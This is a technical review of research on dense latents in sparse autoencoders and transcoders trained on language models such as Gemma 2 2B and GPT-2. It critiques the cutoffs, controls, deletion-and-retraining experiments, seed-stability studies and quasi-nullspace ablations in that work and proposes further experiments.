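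Sun and colleagues connect the late break with the rise of alphabet latents and of latents aligned with the unembedding matrix's weak directions. The connection with alphabet latents is doubtful for the main plot, because all the dense ones they list fire on 16% of tokens or fewer and a 20% threshold would exclude them. Unless the unlisted alphabet latents are much denser, something else must be changing the subspace there.

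The median angle can also hide how many directions two subspaces share. Two 20-dimensional subspaces that share 11 directions and are otherwise perpendicular have a median angle of 0°, but the median rises to 90° if they share only nine. A few long-lived directions, such as the context trackers found throughout the model, could therefore persist through the late break without affecting the published median.

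The control was a random sample of 100 non-dense latents at each layer, whose subspaces had median angles near 90°. Gemma 2 2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, and two random 100-dimensional subspaces of it have an expected median angle of about 80°. For smaller subspaces, the expected median would be closer to 90°. The number of dimensions therefore doesn't explain the overlap between dense subspaces.

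But the control can't show that dense latents persist across layers more than sparse ones do. Suppose every latent had an exact copy in the next layer's dictionary. Two independent samples of 100 from 16,384 would share only

$$\frac{100 \times 100}{16{,}384} \approx 0.6$$

latents on average, and the subspaces would still look unrelated. The dense subspaces contain *all* of the latents above the threshold, so they have no such handicap. A fairer control would pick sparse latents at one layer and look for their closest matches at the next.

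### The densest features of a cross-layer transcoder

Anthropic looked at dense units in a different kind of dictionary and published its readings in April 2025. The dictionary was a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features (Anthropic's word for its units), trained on the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how it works. With $\mathbf{x}^{\ell}$ the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $\mathbf{y}^{\ell}$ the output of that layer's MLP, the transcoder computes

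$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(\mathbf{W}^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x}^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} \mathbf{W}^{\ell' \to \ell}_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'} .$$

A transcoder unit reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to reproduce the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Unlike an SAE on the residual stream, a transcoder is not trained to reconstruct signals that merely pass through, so a unit that fires on many tokens is more likely to reflect something the MLPs compute on many tokens.

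Anthropic had often assumed that dense latents were uninterpretable noise. When Brian Chen and Josh Batson inspected the ten densest, they found plausible interpretations for six. Many were low-level features of tokenisation or grammar. The densest responds to content words, while others respond to newlines, commas, places where a sentence is unlikely to end, and places where a sentence or clause might end. Chen and Batson were surprised that these latents existed, because a dictionary of 30 million could have split them into many sparser ones. Since it had not, they suspected that the other four also have some interpretable role.

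The content-word unit is the best outside support for the meaningful-word latents in Gemma. It comes from another company's model and another kind of dictionary, and it was the densest unit in the set, so finding it didn't require a part-of-speech test. Chen and Batson compared it to "phrase-level semantics" latents in early work by Sun and colleagues and saw no clear counterparts for the other units. The support is qualitative because two people proposed the interpretations by inspection, and Anthropic asks readers to treat results in this series like preliminary experiments a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

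Chen and Batson found no antipodal pairs when they joined each unit's decoder vectors for all layers into one long vector and compared the directions. The units for content words, newlines and commas had similarities of about 0.5. The two units that seem most nearly opposite in meaning, for unlikely and possible sentence endings, had a similarity of only −0.14.

This is consistent with the pairs in SAEs. Suppose an MLP writes the same vector whenever a signed signal $s$ is far from zero in either direction. An SAE needs opposite decoder vectors to reconstruct $s$ itself, but a transcoder only has to match the MLP's output, so it can use two units with opposite *encoder* vectors and the same decoder vector. Chen and Batson compared only decoder vectors, which wouldn't reveal such a pair.

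### Cutoffs, overlaps and coverage

Sun and colleagues needed a yes-or-no rule for each class to plot how many latents belong to it at each layer. They say they chose reasonable cutoffs for illustration and don't expect the tests to be perfect. When a latent passed two tests, they assigned it to the class that comes first in this order. The order reflects their confidence in each test.

| Priority | Class | Cutoff |
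|---|---|---|
| 1 | Context position | Correlation above 0.4 or below −0.4 |
| 2 | Sentence position | Correlation above 0.4 or below −0.4 |
| 3 | Alphabet | At least 90 of 100 tokens share a first character |
| 4 | Nullspace (linked to entropy) | Over 0.2 of the encoder vector in the unembedding matrix's ten weakest directions |
| 5 | Context-binding | Over 75% of steering flips in the right direction |
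| 6 | Paragraph position | Correlation above 0.4 or below −0.4 |
| 7 | Meaningful word | AUC above 0.75 |
| 8 | Principal component | Cosine similarity above 0.75 |

Only a few latents passed two tests, most often either the sentence and paragraph tests or the meaningful-word test and one other. The plot undercounts latents that respond to meaningful words because that category ranks seventh.

The meaningful-word test accepts only high AUCs, so a latent that fired only on function words would fail it, even though knowing that a token is a meaningful word would predict very well that the latent is inactive. A single cutoff is also harder for less dense latents to meet. If half of all tokens are meaningful words, a latent with a frequency of 20% can reach an AUC of 0.75 with 90% of its activations on them, while one with a frequency of 10% needs 95%.

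Sun and colleagues' eight classes explain less than half of the dense latents. Coverage varies by layer. At layer 25, alphabet latents make up 20% of the dense latents and nullspace latents make up 40%, so these two tests alone could cover up to 60%. Coverage at other layers must be lower on average to bring the total below half. The unexplained latents could include mixtures, arbitrary axes of a real subspace, or signals that nobody has designed a test for. For instance, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* mentions latents that fire on numeric data, but none of the eight classes is for numbers.

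### How many matches chance would give

The position tests used about five million tokens and the meaningful-word test used 200,000, so a latent unrelated to the tested variable would almost never reach the cutoff by chance. The bigger concern is that an arbitrary direction in the residual stream may be related to many variables at once. A useful chance baseline would be the share of arbitrary directions that receive a label when each is given a threshold that makes it fire as often as a real dense latent.

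That share depends heavily on how the arbitrary directions are drawn. In 2,304 dimensions, the cosine between a fixed direction and a uniformly random one has a standard deviation of about 0.02, so none would pass the principal-component test. But an SAE's vectors are not uniformly random, because training pulls them towards directions in which the activations vary. If random directions instead follow the covariance of the activations, fewer than one in a thousand would pass when the first component holds 10% of the variance, and about 8% would pass when it holds 30%.

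The evidence is strongest for alphabet latents, and the published counts allow a comparison with non-dense latents. Of the roughly 16,300 non-dense latents at layer 25, 93 (0.6%) pass the test, compared with 20% of dense latents, which is about 35 times the rate. Many of the 93 are probably real letter latents too, so the rate for arbitrary directions is likely even lower.

The other tests described here lack such a figure, and small error rates add up. If each of the eight tests passed 5% of arbitrary directions, independently of the others, then

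$$1 - 0.95^8 \approx 34\%$$

of those directions would receive at least one label. At 1% per test, the total would be about 8%. The difference matters a lot when the real latents' total is below one half. Searching over descriptions adds to the problem. Twenty part-of-speech categories allow about a million combinations, and Sun and colleagues combined five of them after the separate categories had scored poorly. Theirs is a natural combination, but testing it on a different model's SAE, without further adjustment, would be more convincing.

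In their protein work, Jedryszek and Crook call a latent interpretable only if their language-model judge identifies the odd one out among five fragments at least half the time. Guessing would be right 20% of the time, and with 24 or more trials per latent, it would reach the cutoff at most once in a thousand. They also stored a weaker flag for results better than chance at the 5% level. Guessing alone would give that flag to about seven of their 141 latents, and 61 received it.

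In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B while holding some parts at or near their random starting values. These baselines are a ready source of arbitrary directions for language models. One version freezes the encoder vectors, so training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder. The baselines scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. On a test of how well individual latents detect known concepts, they scored 0.69, compared with 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. A good score on such tests is therefore poor evidence that training found the model's own features.

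Korznikov and colleagues didn't report results for dense latents separately. Running the eight tests on the dense latents of a frozen-encoder SAE, at the same layer and with matching firing frequencies, would supply the missing chance rates. If 10% of those latents passed the meaningful-word test and 60% of the trained ones did, the label would be informative. If the two shares were similar, the test would mostly be measuring how strongly Gemma's activations vary with word class, which could show up in any direction.

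Their synthetic experiment used 3,200 known features with widely varying frequencies. Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of these features, almost all of them among the most frequent, so a frequent latent was much more likely than a rare one to match a true feature. However, even the most frequent features were present in only about 6% of samples, which is below the threshold for a dense latent.

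## Retraining experiments that remove or vary possible causes

The statistical tests describe latents in already trained SAEs. To find out why dense latents form, an experimenter can change one thing about the activations or the training run, train a new SAE, and count its dense latents.

### Deleting the dense subspace

For their central experiment, Sun and colleagues trained their own TopK SAEs instead of using Gemma Scope. Each was trained on the residual stream at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, using one billion tokens of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. They measured firing frequencies on 100 million tokens of C4, a different web corpus.

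They first trained an ordinary SAE and took the decoder vectors of all latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens. With $\mathbf{P}$ the projection onto the span of those vectors, they replaced every activation with

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{P}\mathbf{x},$$

which has no component in the dense subspace. They then trained a second SAE on these reduced activations. As a control, they picked equally many non-dense latents from the first SAE, removed their span in the same way and trained a third SAE. They ran the whole comparison twice, with dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

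At both sizes, the SAE trained without the dense subspace had far fewer dense latents than either the original SAE or the control. Sun and colleagues report "virtually no" dense latents in their introduction but "much fewer" where they present the result, so a few probably remained. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that no new dense latents formed in the same experiment. Judging by its similar title, it looks like an earlier version of the same project, so I would not count it as an independent replication.

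The result is more convincing because TopK keeps the number of active latents per token at $K$ whatever the activations contain. If dense latents filled ten of those places before the deletion, other latents had to fill them afterwards. A training procedure with a general tendency to produce frequently active latents could have filled those places with them again.

The experiment set the deleted component to zero instead of its average value, but this also doesn't matter because the two choices differ by a constant vector, which the biases of the new SAE can absorb.

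### Which explanations survive the deletion

New dense latents did not form in the remaining directions, as they should have if the loss, the initial weights or the value of $K$ were enough to create them. In Nanda's experiment, by contrast, a new cluster of rare latents formed along another direction when he barred the one they had shared. Something in the activations must therefore drive most dense latents, and it must be confined to a small part of the space. Gemma Scope's dictionary for layer 25 has about 105 dense latents. If the TopK SAE had a similar number, the deletion removed at most 105 of 2,304 dimensions, or less than 5%.

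The small size of the subspace also rules out a mixture in which some dense latents come from random overlap between sparse features. Such overlap creates noise in every direction, so deleting 5% of the directions would leave nearly all of the noise, and the dense latents it caused should have returned.

A mixture could still pass the test if its features all lean the same way. Suppose 500 features, each present on 0.1% of tokens, have unit directions with a component of 0.3 along one common line. Without that line, each feature keeps

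$$\sqrt{1 - 0.3^2} \approx 95\%$$

of its length. The new SAE can still find all 500, but there is no longer a line along which their contributions add up. The dense latent disappears for good, although the model never represented a dense property.

To detect such a mixture, one could try to predict the deleted component of each activation from the latents that the retrained SAE activates on the same token. For a mixture, the prediction should be nearly perfect, because the deleted component is a weighted sum of features that the retrained SAE still represents. A separate dense signal, such as position in the context, should be much harder to predict from sparse latents. The test would be less clear for a dense signal closely tied to sparse ones, as sentence position is to full stops.

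### How well the control matched

The control removed the same number of latents but probably much less variance. By the earlier estimates, an average dense latent in Gemma Scope's layer-25 dictionary fires about 20 to 40 times as often as an average non-dense one. If both were equally strong when active, the dense latent would contribute 20 to 40 times as much squared length to the reconstruction. One antipodal pair of dense latents also lies close to the direction of greatest variance.

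Removing so much variance might have disturbed training in some general way that kept dense latents from forming. This is less likely with a TopK SAE than with other designs, because TopK has no sparsity penalty that could suppress latents when activations are weaker. Halving every activation would halve the latents' values, but the same latents would fire. Still, a matched control would be easy to construct by removing the highest-variance directions *outside* the dense subspace until the total variance removed equals that in the main experiment. If dense latents then formed as usual, the amount of variance removed could not explain their absence in the main experiment.

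Even with a perfect control, the experiment could not show that the dense latents represent a signal from the language model. If someone added strong, normally distributed noise along one fixed direction to every recorded activation before training the SAE, the SAE would represent the noise with two dense latents, one for each sign. Deleting that direction and retraining would remove both latents, as in the real experiment, even though the noise was never in the language model.

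The deletion experiment shows where the activations vary on most tokens and that this variation produces dense latents. Retraining an SAE can't provide evidence that later computation in the model depends on this variation, because the experiment doesn't use the language model's output.

An experimenter could add noise along a random direction and raise its variance step by step to find the level at which a dense pair forms. If most real dense directions had variance well above that level, their variance alone would be enough to explain their latents. Directions below it would need another explanation, perhaps a distribution far from normal.

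### The choice of the last layer

The deletion results are for layer 25 only. This layer is unusual because dense latents are most common there and many of them are closely tied to the output, such as those for the first letter of the next token.

Layers 10 to 22 have a different dense subspace, which contains latents that seem to follow the current topic. A mixture is perhaps more plausible there. For example, features for hundreds of specific legal or medical subjects might all share a component that marks formal prose, and an SAE could turn that component into a dense latent. The result at layer 25 doesn't show whether this happens.

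Repeating the experiment at other layers would take little compute. Sun and colleagues estimate that training their SAEs, recording activations and generating text with Gemma takes about 30 hours in total on one A6000, a workstation graphics card. Layers 5 and 12 would be good choices, because layer 5 has clear sentence and paragraph latents and layer 12 has the topic latents. It would be even more useful for another group to repeat the experiment on another model.

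### Training length, width and L0

Sun and colleagues tracked the number of dense latents during training for every SAE in the deletion experiment. The counts leveled off within about the first 100,000 steps, which suggests that dense latents are not left over from ending training too soon. By contrast, longer training kept eliminating the ultralow-density latents that Bricken and colleagues found in 2023.

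Sun and colleagues take the early plateau as a sign that dense latents reflect consistent structure in the residual stream. The plateau does seem to rule out unfinished training as the cause, but it can't rule out every artifact, because the curve would also be flat if gradient descent were stuck in a poor solution. It is also unsurprising that dense latents appear early, since gradient descent learns directions faster if they are active often, whatever the variation along them represents.

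Varying dictionary width is a better test of the mixture explanation, because a mixture should split into separate latents as the dictionary gets wider. The deletion experiment gave the same pattern at both widths, but doubling the width may not be enough to split a mixture of hundreds of features. The pair on the first principal component at layer 12 persisted at every width and L0 tested. This is evidence against a mixture, but any dictionary should learn a pair along the direction of greatest variance.

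The same comparison would be more informative for latents with a clear label. If the sentence-position latent at layer 5 is a real unit, it should keep its direction in a dictionary eight times as large. Sun and colleagues used only one width and one L0 per layer for most of their interpretations, which they list as a limitation.

### Random seeds

Another way to separate the explanations is to train two SAEs that differ only in their random initial weights. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that the dense subspace is robust to changes in the seed, but the individual dense latents are not. The abstract gives no figures.

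The subspace recurs across seeds but the individual latents do not, as one would expect if the model has a real dense subspace and the SAE's axes within it are more or less arbitrary. If each dense latent represented a feature with its own direction, the individual latents should recur too, and if the latents depended on random initialisation, even the subspace should not recur. Agreement between seeds does not prove on its own that the dense subspace is real, but together with the deletion experiment it makes a fairly good case.

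A decoder vector can match a subspace perfectly without matching any latent in it. Let $\mathbf{d}$ be a dense decoder vector from one run, $\mathbf{P}_A$ the projection onto the dense subspace of another run, and $\mathbf{d}^A_j$ that run's dense decoder vectors, all of length one. The two measures are

$$\|\mathbf{P}_A \mathbf{d}\| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_j\ \mathbf{d}^A_j \cdot \mathbf{d}.$$

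If each run covers the same 50-dimensional subspace with 50 mutually orthogonal antipodal pairs, but each run's set of pairs is rotated at random within it, the first measure is exactly 1 while the second averages only about 0.35.

The axes are probably not arbitrary everywhere, because for normally distributed signals the SAE's loss is the same for every choice of axes only if the signals have equal variance. SAEs trained with different seeds should therefore learn the same direction when its variance is far higher than the rest, but different directions where several have similar variance. The pair of latents on the first principal component fits this expectation. A table of how well each dense latent recurs across seeds would show how many others fit it.

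The labels from the statistical tests may not hold across seeds. A latent that follows sentence position in one dictionary could be replaced, under another seed, by two latents that each follow a blend of sentence and paragraph position. The subspace would contain sentence position in both dictionaries, but neither new latent would fit the original label.

### A larger study of seeds

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied seed dependence by training 96 TopK SAEs on the layer 7 residual stream of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 latents and $K = 64$, and each saw the same one billion tokens in the same order, so only the initial weights differed. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if that run's SAE had a decoder vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the latent's own. They called a latent stable if it reappeared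 in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

Most latents reappeared in either nearly all runs or almost none, and the average latent reappeared in about 75% of runs. The unstable latents looked random individually, but as a group they occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones. The main directions of the unstable group in one run also described the unstable groups in other runs well.

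To show how this can happen, Gerasimov and colleagues built synthetic activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features. Eighty pointed in general directions, while the other twenty lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. Across seeds, the SAEs recovered the first eighty almost perfectly. They could also find the plane containing the other twenty, but latents for those features reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

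This resembles the reported behaviour of dense latents, but the cause is different. The synthetic plane has ten times as many features as dimensions. A dense subspace could leave the axes undetermined even with no more features than dimensions, because its signals are active nearly all the time.

The latents studied in GPT-2 also differ from dense latents. Unstable ones fired on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%, so most latents in both groups are far below the 10% threshold. Within that range, latents that fired more often were more reproducible. Removing unstable latents also did little damage to the reconstruction, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to make up for their lower frequency. Dense latents should matter much more to the reconstruction. If they are still unstable, they break the general pattern, and a separate explanation such as arbitrary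 axes becomes more plausible.

The 96 SAEs would be ideal for checking this, but a cutoff of 0.7 is too lenient. If an SAE has two perpendicular antipodal pairs in a plane, adjacent decoder vectors are 90° apart, so any direction in the plane is within 45° of one of them and has a cosine of at least 0.707 with it. A second SAE's latents in that plane would therefore all count as matched, however far its pairs were rotated. A cutoff of 0.9, combined with the subspace measure above, would reveal the rotation.

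Longer training doesn't remove seed dependence. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the training budget from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, and the unstable share fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%. Arbitrary axes would behave the same way, because further training cannot favour one solution over another when their losses are equal.

### Matching groups of latents

Looking for the single nearest partner is a poor way to compare two dictionaries that divide the same subspace differently. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, propose a method that allows a latent to have several partners. They give each latent a weight equal to its average squared activation, scaled so that the weights in each SAE add up to one. They then find the cheapest way to move the weight of one SAE onto the other, where moving weight between similar latents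 costs little. (Technically, this is an optimal transport problem with an added term that spreads the weight slightly.)

Weighting the average by squared activation suits dense latents, which are fewer than 1% of a typical dictionary and hardly affect an unweighted average. With this weighting, they could make up a tenth of the total or more.

The method can also compare groups. If $P_{jk}$ is the weight that moves from latent $j$ in the first SAE to latent $k$ in the second, and $a_j$ is the total weight of latent $j$, then

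$$\theta_{I,J} = \frac{\sum_{j \in I}\sum_{k \in J} P_{jk}}{\sum_{j \in I} a_j}$$

is the share of group $I$'s weight that ends up in group $J$. Suvorikova and colleagues derive confidence intervals for this share but don't single out dense latents. Taking $I$ and $J$ to be the dense latents of two runs would give a direct test. Arbitrary axes predict a share close to one, with the weight of each individual latent divided among several partners. Dense features with their own directions predict the same high share, but with nearly all of each latent's weight going to one partner.

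The result would depend on whether similarity is measured by comparing decoder vectors or by how often latents fire together. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two latents can have identical decoder vectors and never fire together, or perpendicular decoder vectors and always fire together. Both measures are probably worth trying for dense latents, because position, topic and grammar can all vary at once and latents for unrelated signals will often fire on the same tokens.

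### Transformers with random weights

If dense latents reflect something that a language model learned, SAEs trained on a model that has learned nothing should lack them. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs with $K = 32$ on the residual stream of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They did this for the trained models and for several versions without learned weights. They also ran the trained models on noise by giving each token a new random vector in place of its embedding.

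In the larger models, latents from random transformers had automated interpretability scores similar to those of latents from trained transformers, while latents from the noise control scored near chance. But the comparison doesn't cover dense latents. Heap and colleagues scored 100 randomly chosen latents per SAE. If dense latents made up 0.64% of the dictionary, as at Gemma's last layer, that sample would include fewer than one on average. They also don't report the number of latents by activation frequency in their main results.

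Such a count would mean something different for each version of the model.

| Source of the activations | What they still contain | What dense latents there would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model, noise as input | Learned weights, but no text | The weights amplify certain directions, or the SAE creates dense latents by itself |
| Random weights, trained embeddings | Text, learned similarities between tokens, the causal mask | Learned layers are unnecessary |
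| Random weights and embeddings | Text and the causal mask | No learning is necessary |

Dense latents in a random transformer would therefore not have to be artifacts of the SAE. The causal mask remains and could produce a dense positional signal without any training. Finding no dense latents would be easier to interpret, because it would mean that the text, the architecture and the SAE's loss together are not enough to produce them.

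Heap and colleagues found that latents in random transformers tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens at every depth, while latents in trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers. Even the most common tokens in English text, such as "the" and the comma, each make up only around 5% of all tokens, so a latent for a single token can hardly be dense. Any dense latents in a random model would therefore have to respond to something else.

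Other comparisons show that learned weights do affect what an SAE finds. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared an SAE trained on the original Pythia-70m with one trained on a version whose weights were random except for the embeddings. These two SAEs had little in common, whereas separate SAEs trained on the original model were more alike. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs with different seeds on a randomly initialised GPT-2 and found that the share of stable latents fell sharply, although automated interpretability scores could still be high.

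Comparing the SAEs for random and trained GPT-2 could also show how much of the positional signal comes from learning. The learned position embeddings of GPT-2 small lie mostly in three dimensions, which gives an SAE a few strong directions to represent with dense latents. Newly initialised position embeddings are random vectors that spread over all 768 dimensions, with no dominant direction. If the dense positional latents at middle layers come from the learned embeddings, they should be missing from the SAEs for the random model. Any that remained would probably come from the causal mask.

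## Interventions on dense directions inside the model

Interventions inside the language model can show whether the model depends on the information a dense latent records. An experimenter changes the residual stream along the latent's decoder vector while the model processes text, runs the remaining layers, and compares the output with that of an ordinary run. Ablation sets the stream's component along the vector to a constant, so the component no longer carries information. Steering moves the component towards a chosen value.

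Sun and colleagues intervened on two of their classes of dense latents in Gemma 2 2B. They ablated nullspace latents, which read from directions that the unembedding matrix maps almost to zero. They also steered context-binding latents, which fire on long runs of text and seem to represent different topics in different passages.

### Directions with almost no direct effect on the output

A singular value decomposition shows how strongly the unembedding matrix $\mathbf{W}_U$ responds to each direction of the residual stream. It finds perpendicular unit directions $\mathbf{v}_j$ in the stream, and perpendicular unit directions $\mathbf{u}_j$ in the space of token scores, such that

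$$\mathbf{W}_U \mathbf{v}_j = \sigma_j \mathbf{u}_j .$$

Moving the final residual stream by one unit along $\mathbf{v}_j$ changes the scores by a vector of length $\sigma_j$, the corresponding singular value. If $\sigma_j$ is close to zero, the scores hardly change.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* that about a dozen directions in GPT-2 small's residual stream have almost no effect on the token scores. The singular values of the unembedding matrix drop sharply to almost zero around the 755th of 768. The matrix's shape doesn't require this, since 50,257 token scores are more than enough for it to respond to every direction. These directions form a quasi-nullspace because their singular values are close to zero, whereas those of a true nullspace are exactly zero.

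*Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) had already studied the same end of the spectrum in LLaMA 2 models, using the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values. Cancedda started from the idea that a model could keep long-range information there without disturbing its next prediction. When Cancedda removed these "dark" components from the residual stream of the 13-billion-parameter model after an early layer, its predictions became much worse, which suggests that the model uses these components.

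### How such a direction can change the model's confidence

Before the unembedding matrix is applied, Gemma normalises the stream with RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. Split the final vector into $\mathbf{z}$, the part in the quasi-nullspace, and $\mathbf{y}$, the perpendicular rest. With $n$ dimensions, and with RMSNorm's learned weights absorbed into $\mathbf{W}_U$, the scores are approximately

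$$\frac{\sqrt{n}\;\mathbf{W}_U\mathbf{y}}{\sqrt{\|\mathbf{y}\|^2+\|\mathbf{z}\|^2}} .$$

The nullspace part is absent from the numerator but remains in the denominator, so a longer $\mathbf{z}$ shrinks every score by the same factor. The ranking of the tokens stays the same, but their probabilities become more even, which raises the entropy of the prediction.

For example, if $\mathbf{z}$ is three-quarters as long as $\mathbf{y}$, the whole vector is 1.25 times as long as $\mathbf{y}$, and every score falls by a fifth. For two candidate tokens whose scores would otherwise differ by 4, the gap shrinks to 3.2, the more likely token's probability falls from 98.2% to 96.1%, and the entropy nearly doubles, from 0.13 to 0.24 bits.

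Stolfo and colleagues showed that individual neurons called "entropy neurons" work this way. These neurons sit in the last layer and have large output weights but little direct effect on the scores. The researchers fixed each neuron at its average value and measured how much the model's loss changed over 25,600 tokens. They then repeated the ablation while holding the normalisation's denominator at its original value, which blocks any effect that passes through the length of the stream. In GPT-2 small, the two results did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but they differed substantially for six entropy neurons. In some of those cases, the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total.

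*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), a follow-up on GPT-2 medium, ablated the top three such neurons together. In the original model, this changed entropy disproportionately more than loss, which is consistent with neurons that adjust confidence more than they change the predicted token.

### Which dense latents read the quasi-nullspace

Sun and colleagues suspected that an SAE would devote some dense latents to the quasi-nullspace, because it holds a substantial part of the stream's length. To find them, they computed the fraction of each latent's encoder vector $\mathbf{e}_i$ that lies in the ten directions with the smallest singular values. Written as a proper fraction of the norm, this is

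$$\alpha_{10} = \frac{1}{\|\mathbf{e}_i\|}\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{10}(\mathbf{v}_{-j}\cdot\mathbf{e}_i)^2}\,,$$

where $\mathbf{v}_{-1}$ is the direction with the smallest singular value, $\mathbf{v}_{-2}$ the next smallest, and so on.

The printed equation appears to add the ten projections without squaring them, which doesn't match the description. Projections of 0.5 and −0.5 would then cancel, although a unit vector with those projections has 71% of its length in the subspace. Ten projections of 0.32 would add up to 3.2, but a fraction of the length can't exceed 1. The result would also depend on the sign of each singular vector, which is arbitrary. Stolfo and colleagues used the correct norm in their test for neurons, so this may be only a notation error. If the code had the same error, the counts would need recalculating.

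At layer 25, 99.6% of latents have a fraction below 0.2, which leaves about 66 of the 16,384 at or above it. Sun and colleagues report that 75% of these are dense, or between 40 and 50 latents allowing for rounding, and that these dense latents make up 40% of all dense latents at the layer. Only about one in a thousand non-dense latents has a fraction that high, so the link with density is very strong.

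A fraction of 0.2 is easy to misread, however. It is a share of the vector's length, and the corresponding share of its *squared* length is 4%. This is still far above chance, since a random direction in 2,304 dimensions would have a fraction of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{10}{2304}} \approx 0.07 .$$

But a latent that barely passes has 96% of its squared length outside the quasi-nullspace, so it may mainly encode something unrelated to it. This seems true of many latents. If the 40 to 50 dense ones form antipodal pairs, they define 20 to 25 lines, but at most ten lines can be mutually perpendicular in ten dimensions.

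These latents are also hard to interpret by looking at where they fire. They mostly promote "under-trained" tokens, which rarely appeared in the model's training data.

### Ablating the nullspace latents

For each latent they tested, Sun and colleagues replaced the stream's component along the decoder vector with the component that the SAE's decoder bias has along it. With $\mathbf{d}$ the unit decoder vector and $\mathbf{b}$ the bias,

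$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \big(\mathbf{d}\cdot(\mathbf{b}-\mathbf{x})\big)\,\mathbf{d} .$$

They did this on 10,000 tokens of the C4 web corpus and measured the change in entropy at each token. They tested the latents with a fraction above 0.3, using only one from each antipodal pair because both members lie on the same line. For comparison, they ablated 50 randomly selected latents.

Some of the nullspace latents changed the entropy much more than the random ones did. Latent 14325 was the outlier, and ablating it lowered the entropy. When Sun and colleagues froze the RMSNorm denominator and repeated the ablation, the effect shrank substantially. The combined activation of 14325 and its antipodal partner, 13748, correlates strongly with the entropy of the model's output.

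The 50 random latents are a weak baseline because a sample that small is unlikely to include a dense latent, and the direction of a rare latent probably carries much less variance. Ablating dense latents with similar variance outside the quasi-nullspace would show whether an effect this large on entropy is specific to nullspace latents or occurs with any high-variance direction.

Freezing the denominator gives better evidence because it shows how the direction affects the output, but it doesn't show that the model uses the direction to regulate its confidence. If the component along a nullspace direction has mean $\mu$ and variance $v$, an ablation that fixes it at $\mu$ reduces its average contribution to the squared length of the stream from $\mu^2+v$ to $\mu^2$. The stream gets shorter on average, RMSNorm divides by less, and the prediction becomes more confident. This would happen even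 if the component were random noise, and freezing the denominator would remove the effect in that case too. The correlation with entropy has a similar weakness, since a longer nullspace component raises entropy whether or not the model uses it to regulate confidence.

If the component regulates confidence rather than adding noise, it should be large when caution is warranted. Stolfo and colleagues tested this for one of GPT-2 small's entropy neurons by capping its activation at the average and comparing the loss on each token with and without the cap. The neuron slightly worsened correct predictions but prevented large losses when the model was confidently wrong. In one passage, the model confidently and wrongly predicted "otherapy" after the word-piece "Mes", and the neuron reduced the loss.

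They also studied the neuron on repeated text, where language models become very confident because they can copy what came before. They repeated a sequence of 100 tokens and, during the repetition, capped the neuron's activation at its average from the first pass. Entropy fell by up to 70%. Disabling the attention heads that detect repetition made the neuron much less active, so its activity on repeated text depends on the model detecting the repetition.

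Sun and colleagues measured entropy but not loss, so there is no equivalent evidence for latent 14325. Existing results make it very likely that the model's output depends on this direction, and the work on neurons makes confidence regulation the most plausible reason. Repeating the token-by-token loss comparison on the same 10,000 tokens would be a small experiment.

### The nullspace latents with negligible effects

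Sun and colleagues found that ablating several of the nullspace latents had almost no effect on entropy. They speculate that some of these latents record the attention-sink signal. An attention head must distribute a fixed total of attention among the tokens available to it, so when none of them holds useful information, the head puts most of its attention on the first token.

Cancedda linked this signal to the dark directions with two experiments on LLaMA 2 13B. In the first, Cancedda replaced the dark components with those of a different text at the same token position, rather than deleting them. This swap changes the dark components of every token except the first, whose vector is identical in every text. After the swap, restoring the last 5% of directions no longer produced the sudden improvement seen after deletion. The sudden improvement reappeared in the second experiment, when Cancedda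 filtered only the first token's vector. So most of the damage from deleting dark components came from a single token per text. An average over all tokens would hide this, and the ablation effects of dense latents might be just as uneven across tokens.

The attention-sink explanation fits latents at layer 25 of Gemma poorly, because no attention block comes after that layer and so no head can use the signal. In LLaMA 2 13B, the last few layers erase the sink vector from the first token's residual stream. If some of Gemma's dense latents do record a sink signal at layer 25, that signal is present in the activations but the model no longer needs it.

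This possibility means that a dense latent could be neither an artifact of SAE training nor part of a computation still in progress. At the last layer, a latent that lay entirely in the quasi-nullspace and had no effect through RMSNorm would have no remaining function.

The published ablations don't quite establish this for any latent. A latent with a fraction of 0.3 still has 91% of its squared length outside the ten weakest directions, so removing it could change which token is most likely while barely changing the average entropy. A unit that has no effect on one measure may still matter on another. In May 2026, Anthropic described two units of a cross-layer transcoder that both respond to the colour green. On a prompt about the colour of grass, inhibiting the first changed the answer to "Red", while inhibiting the second had no effect. On a prompt about green's hexadecimal code, however,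 steering against the second changed the answer to the code for blue.

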